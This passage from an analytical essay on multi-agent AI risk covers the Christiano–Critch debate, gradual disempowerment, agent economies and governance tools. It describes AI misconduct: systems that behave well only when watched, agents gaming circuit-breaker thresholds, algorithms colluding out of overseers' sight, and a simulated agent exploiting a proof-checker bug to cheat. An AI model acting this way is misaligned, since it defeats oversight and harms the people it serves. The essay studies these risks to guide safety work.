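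Christiano regards a system as a typical case of misalignment if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants, or if it behaves well only when someone can check. On this reading, the situation in the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the companies' AI systems are misaligned, and better alignment would fix it.

One reader suggested that the disagreement might be about how much work the checks take. If a few people can correct a system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If checking it takes a large fraction of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description fits better.

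Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a good reason for caution if a single bad decision can't be undone. The warning matters less if someone can correct mistakes as they happen, as in a company that still consults its board.

### How fast would the ruthless win?

Critch's main answer was that selection favors entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources, because they tend to outcompete those that want other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that selection works in this direction but thought the effect would be extremely slow. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

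We can check this by assuming that wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. If the economy grows by a factor G, and a small group's growth rate is r times the average, the fraction of its original share that the group keeps is

$$G^{\,r-1}$$

Saving 95% instead of 99% makes r about 0.96. The table shows what happens to different groups while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

| Growth rate compared with the average | Fraction of original share kept |
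|---|---|
| 96% | 69% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

In the first row, the group loses slightly less than a third of its share, which supports Christiano's case even more than his own estimate does. By then, a ten-thousandth of the economy would equal everything the world produces today, so maintaining people's present standard of living would cost very little. Christiano added that taxes usually transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save less.

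But saving isn't the only thing that affects growth. If a company grows half as fast as its rivals because it waits for its owners' approval, it ends up in the last row. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much growth a company gives up by staying faithful to people, which someone could measure.

Besides saving, Critch described another advantage, which is that groups with unified values coordinate better. He credited this idea to Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment. Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group in one culture comes to care more about efficiency, and its companies do so well that the other culture copies them. The efficiency-minded groups in both cultures then cooperate easily because they share a simple aim.

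Christiano asked for a concrete example. If the United States and China both have companies that make widgets, an American company that gave its best ideas to Chinese companies for free would lose out to one that sold them. This is a strong objection to the story as Critch told it, because competition that eliminates generous companies can't also favor companies that make sacrifices to maximize total production. Critch replied that two companies could still make mutually beneficial deals. Such deals might harm outsiders, but they look more like an ordinary cartel than a new kind of shared purpose.

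Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, doubted that governments would fail to intervene. He argued that a handful of powerful countries could force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including the leaders, would otherwise die. He thought reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a sudden takeover by a single power.

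Another participant described a war that starts even though every AI system is trying to do what its users want. Leaders let their AI systems make military decisions because the systems are good at so many other things. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats, and one of these threats starts a war too quickly for anyone to stop it. Others doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that couldn't forecast the danger. The example still shows a limit of intent alignment, because a system can try to do what someone wants without being good at it.

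### What evidence would separate the two views?

Christiano and Critch agreed that competition can do harm, that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and that work on either alignment or cooperation can help. But Critch expected companies to put a lot of effort into making AI systems obey them, so he thought an extra researcher could do more good by working on cooperation. Christiano thought it was still easier to make progress on alignment.

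An investigator could test some of this with simulated economies of AI agents. In half of them, every agent would faithfully serve an owner, and in the other half the agents would only keep their owners satisfied from day to day. Half of the economies in each group would have strong competition, and the rest would have rules that made agreements easy to enforce.

| Agents | Rules | Christiano's view suggests | Critch's view suggests |
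|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Competitive | People keep most of their influence | People gradually lose influence |
| Faithful | Cooperative | People keep their influence | People keep their influence |
| Unfaithful | Competitive | People lose influence | People lose influence |
| Unfaithful | Cooperative | People still lose influence | Better rules slow the loss |

The first row matters most. The experimenter could settle the result in advance, for example by choosing how much time an agent loses when it consults its owner, so that figure should come from real companies. The experimenter also has to define "faithful", and Christiano might reasonably say that a faithful agent would never have let its owner skip the meetings.

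The AI organizations in the previous section provide a little evidence for each side, because using a different model nearly closed their ethics gap on some tasks but not on others.

### When institutions no longer need people

The Production Web ends in disaster because companies come to act faster than the people who might restrain them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people in the first place. One is that people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that these institutions need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

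If AI replaces most of that work, people lose wages, and with them much of their power as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens think. These effects can reinforce each other, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Some of the damage may come before AI can do the work, since few people will train for years for a job they expect AI to take over.

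In terms of the perturbation test, Kulveit and colleagues think the forces that push societies back towards meeting human needs would weaken. They note that past societies could treat people terribly but eventually collapsed if they didn't support basic human needs. That limit might disappear if AI does the work, even if nobody decides to harm anyone.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows 20-fold while people's share of spending falls from 70% to 7%. People can then spend twice as much as before but have much less influence over what the economy does, which is relative disempowerment. If the price of land has also risen 20-fold, people can afford only a tenth as much land as before. If food and energy prices rise as much, people may struggle to survive in a very rich economy, which is absolute disempowerment.

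Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the problem. They accept that people might stay rich for some time by owning the AI systems and living on the profits, or by receiving a basic income. But shares are only worth something while a government enforces ownership. Retired people show that a group can keep its income and political influence after it stops working, but they are only a partial precedent because their countries still depend on everyone else's work.

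*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may try to stop the process while they still can. Genewein and colleagues list public backlash and regulation among the factors that could slow AI development, though they think competition between countries might override both.

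### Economies of AI agents

Some of these worries don't depend on AI replacing most human work. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) predict that, unless something changes, AI agents will soon trade with one another in a large economy that nobody planned. They also expect this economy to be permeable, meaning that trouble can easily spread from it to the human one. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that many people attribute to automated trading.

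No single company or government controls how permeable such an economy is, because permeability depends on everyone's choices. A bank could refuse to let its agents trade with outsiders, but it would lose business, and its customers could still suffer in a crash that other banks' agents caused. As with the fishing problem, an aligned agent at one bank wouldn't solve this.

Christiano's question about shareholders also leaves out people who aren't shareholders. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. Each algorithm may be doing what its owner wants while customers pay higher prices. Customers could have their own AI agents bargain for them, but *Virtual Agent Economies* reports preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If owners are left to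 bargain over whatever alignment doesn't settle, people with weak agents or none will probably do badly.

*Distributional AGI Safety* raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, first appears in a network of more limited agents. The paper calls this patchwork AGI. For example, one agent might produce a financial report by asking a second to find company records, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. A developer who tested each agent separately might not notice that together they could do something none could do alone.

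To detect such a network, Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents regularly solve problems that no member can, across a wide range of subjects, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. There may be no clear moment when the network becomes generally intelligent, so they recommend following trends as well as setting thresholds. As in earlier comparisons between groups and single agents, whether a group can solve more than its members will depend on which tools the single agents are allowed to use.

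They are fairly optimistic about controlling such a network, because overseers can record what agents send one another more easily than they can interpret the workings of a single huge system. But they acknowledge that agents may interact far too often for people to follow. The pricing algorithms are also a problem for this argument, since they can collude without sending messages an overseer could read.

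### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If groups can be dangerous optimizers, large corporations seem an obvious example, and people sometimes call them superintelligent. *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) describes them as AI systems that are built out of people and could develop goals their members don't share. Yudkowsky explains why he rejects the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics.

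Yudkowsky agrees that corporations are far better than any individual at work that many people can do in parallel. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's best. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov similarly beat a team of players from around the world. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies often make worse strategic decisions than their cleverest employee would.

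He also relies on employees having their own interests. An executive may refuse to commit a crime that would profit the company because the executive would be the one to go to prison. The staff of a tobacco company may help sell a deadly product, but they would object to a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. Any corporation also has to deal with governments, rivals and customers who think as fast as it does.

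These are good reasons not to treat today's corporations as superintelligent, but several depend on the members being human. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that would weaken some of these limits.

| Limit on a human corporation | With AI members |
|---|---|
| Nobody thinks faster than a person | More computing can speed up each member |
| People share knowledge slowly | Members can share memories and some of what they learn directly |
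| New employees bring their own interests | Copies can start with the same dispositions |
| Nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgement | This may remain a problem |

The AI teams that compromised instead of following their expert are some evidence for the last limit. But *The UFAI among us* says that corporations are bad at passing information up the hierarchy, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

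In the third row's case, individual alignment is important even if Critch is right. Human employees are a safeguard because some of them refuse to do terrible things. A company could remove this safeguard by replacing them with AI agents that never refuse. Agents with good values of their own might restore it.

Part of the argument is about how to define superintelligence. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly, as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a group of experts is roughly comparable to a large corporation.

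*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts organizations as intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences and because they have a lot of optimization power. The argument from preferences is the weaker one, because even a market nobody can exploit may have no utility function. The argument from optimization power is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, since a system can strongly steer a few outcomes without being good at everything.

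### Which tools still work?

The developer of a single AI system can give it a goal, correct its mistakes, switch it off and hold somebody responsible for what it does. These methods also work on an automated company if one program makes its decisions and one legal owner is responsible for it. They work less well on a market or a loose network of agents, where there may be nobody to instruct.

Governments can change what is profitable in a market, even though they can't give the market a goal. On the lake, a £3 million tax on overfishing would make keeping to the quota the better choice for each company, whatever its rival did. If the rival kept to its quota, a company would earn £5 million by doing the same and £4 million by overfishing. If the rival overfished, the company would earn £1 million by keeping to its quota and lose £1 million by overfishing. Neither manager would need retraining,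 and a new owner would face the same choice.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar tax for AI agents. If agents fill a shared database with repetitive text, everyone else has to search through it, so an agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant and a low one to add something new. The authority has to measure the harm well enough to set the fee, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that redundancy is sometimes useful.

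Correcting agents works better if it applies to all competitors at once. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, and deposits that agents lose if they cause harm. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its rules against monopolies don't address this competitive pressure.

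Switching off one agent may achieve little if it has already passed its work to others. An overseer would also need to track and stop every task it had delegated. For emergencies, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. These would first slow down the most active agents and, if necessary, pause everything that isn't essential. If the trigger is fixed, agents will probably learn to stay just below it, much as ambulance services recorded arrival times just under their eight-minute target. They therefore recommend triggers that change and stay secret, although honest companies can't plan around rules they don't know. A shutdown also gets harder once people depend on the system for food or medicine, as they do by the end of the Production Web scenario.

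The law can already fine a company without deciding which employee was to blame, and Tomašev and colleagues think a similar arrangement could work for groups of AI agents. A market has no owner to fine, so they suggest linking every agent to a legal owner and requiring insurance, with higher premiums for owners of riskier agents. But someone has to run the registers, audits and circuit breakers, which brings back a central authority that a powerful company or the AI agents themselves might take over.

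An experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), described by Genewein and colleagues, suggests that training agents to object to cheating may help only if their objections have some effect, and that rules against cheating may not work unless some agents are willing to report it. AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some of the others objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the protesters could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in the experimenters.

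### What a measure of optimization power would add

An investigator can use a score in bits to test Critch's claim that correcting one agent may change nothing. Suppose only one baseline run in 1,000 of a simulated economy produces as much as the actual economy, while half leave people with at least as large a share of the output. The economy then scores about 10 bits for production and 1 bit for people's share. If the score for people's share stays at 1 bit when the investigator retrains every company's manager but rises to 6 bits after a change in the tax rules, the rules are the better place to intervene. The opposite result would support Christiano. A score could also reveal strong steering that inspecting the agents separately would miss, as it did in the simulation of natural selection.

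A high score isn't a sign of danger. The system that supplies a large city with food would score very high at feeding people, and we would worry if the score fell. The measure also doesn't show whether anyone intended the outcome, so it can't replace a legal inquiry into who was responsible.

The choice of ordering could hide gradual disempowerment altogether. Because Negishi's weights change with wealth, a market could keep a perfect score while people's share of the wealth fell from 70% to 7%. To detect this, an investigator has to score the economy against an ordering that doesn't change with wealth, such as one that ranks outcomes by how many people can afford food and housing.

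The choice of baseline can also hide the change. If people's share of spending shrinks by 5% of its value each year, it takes 45 years to fall from 70% to 7%. Someone who always used the previous year as the baseline would see only a small change each year. The total decline would be hard to miss if they used a baseline from before it began.
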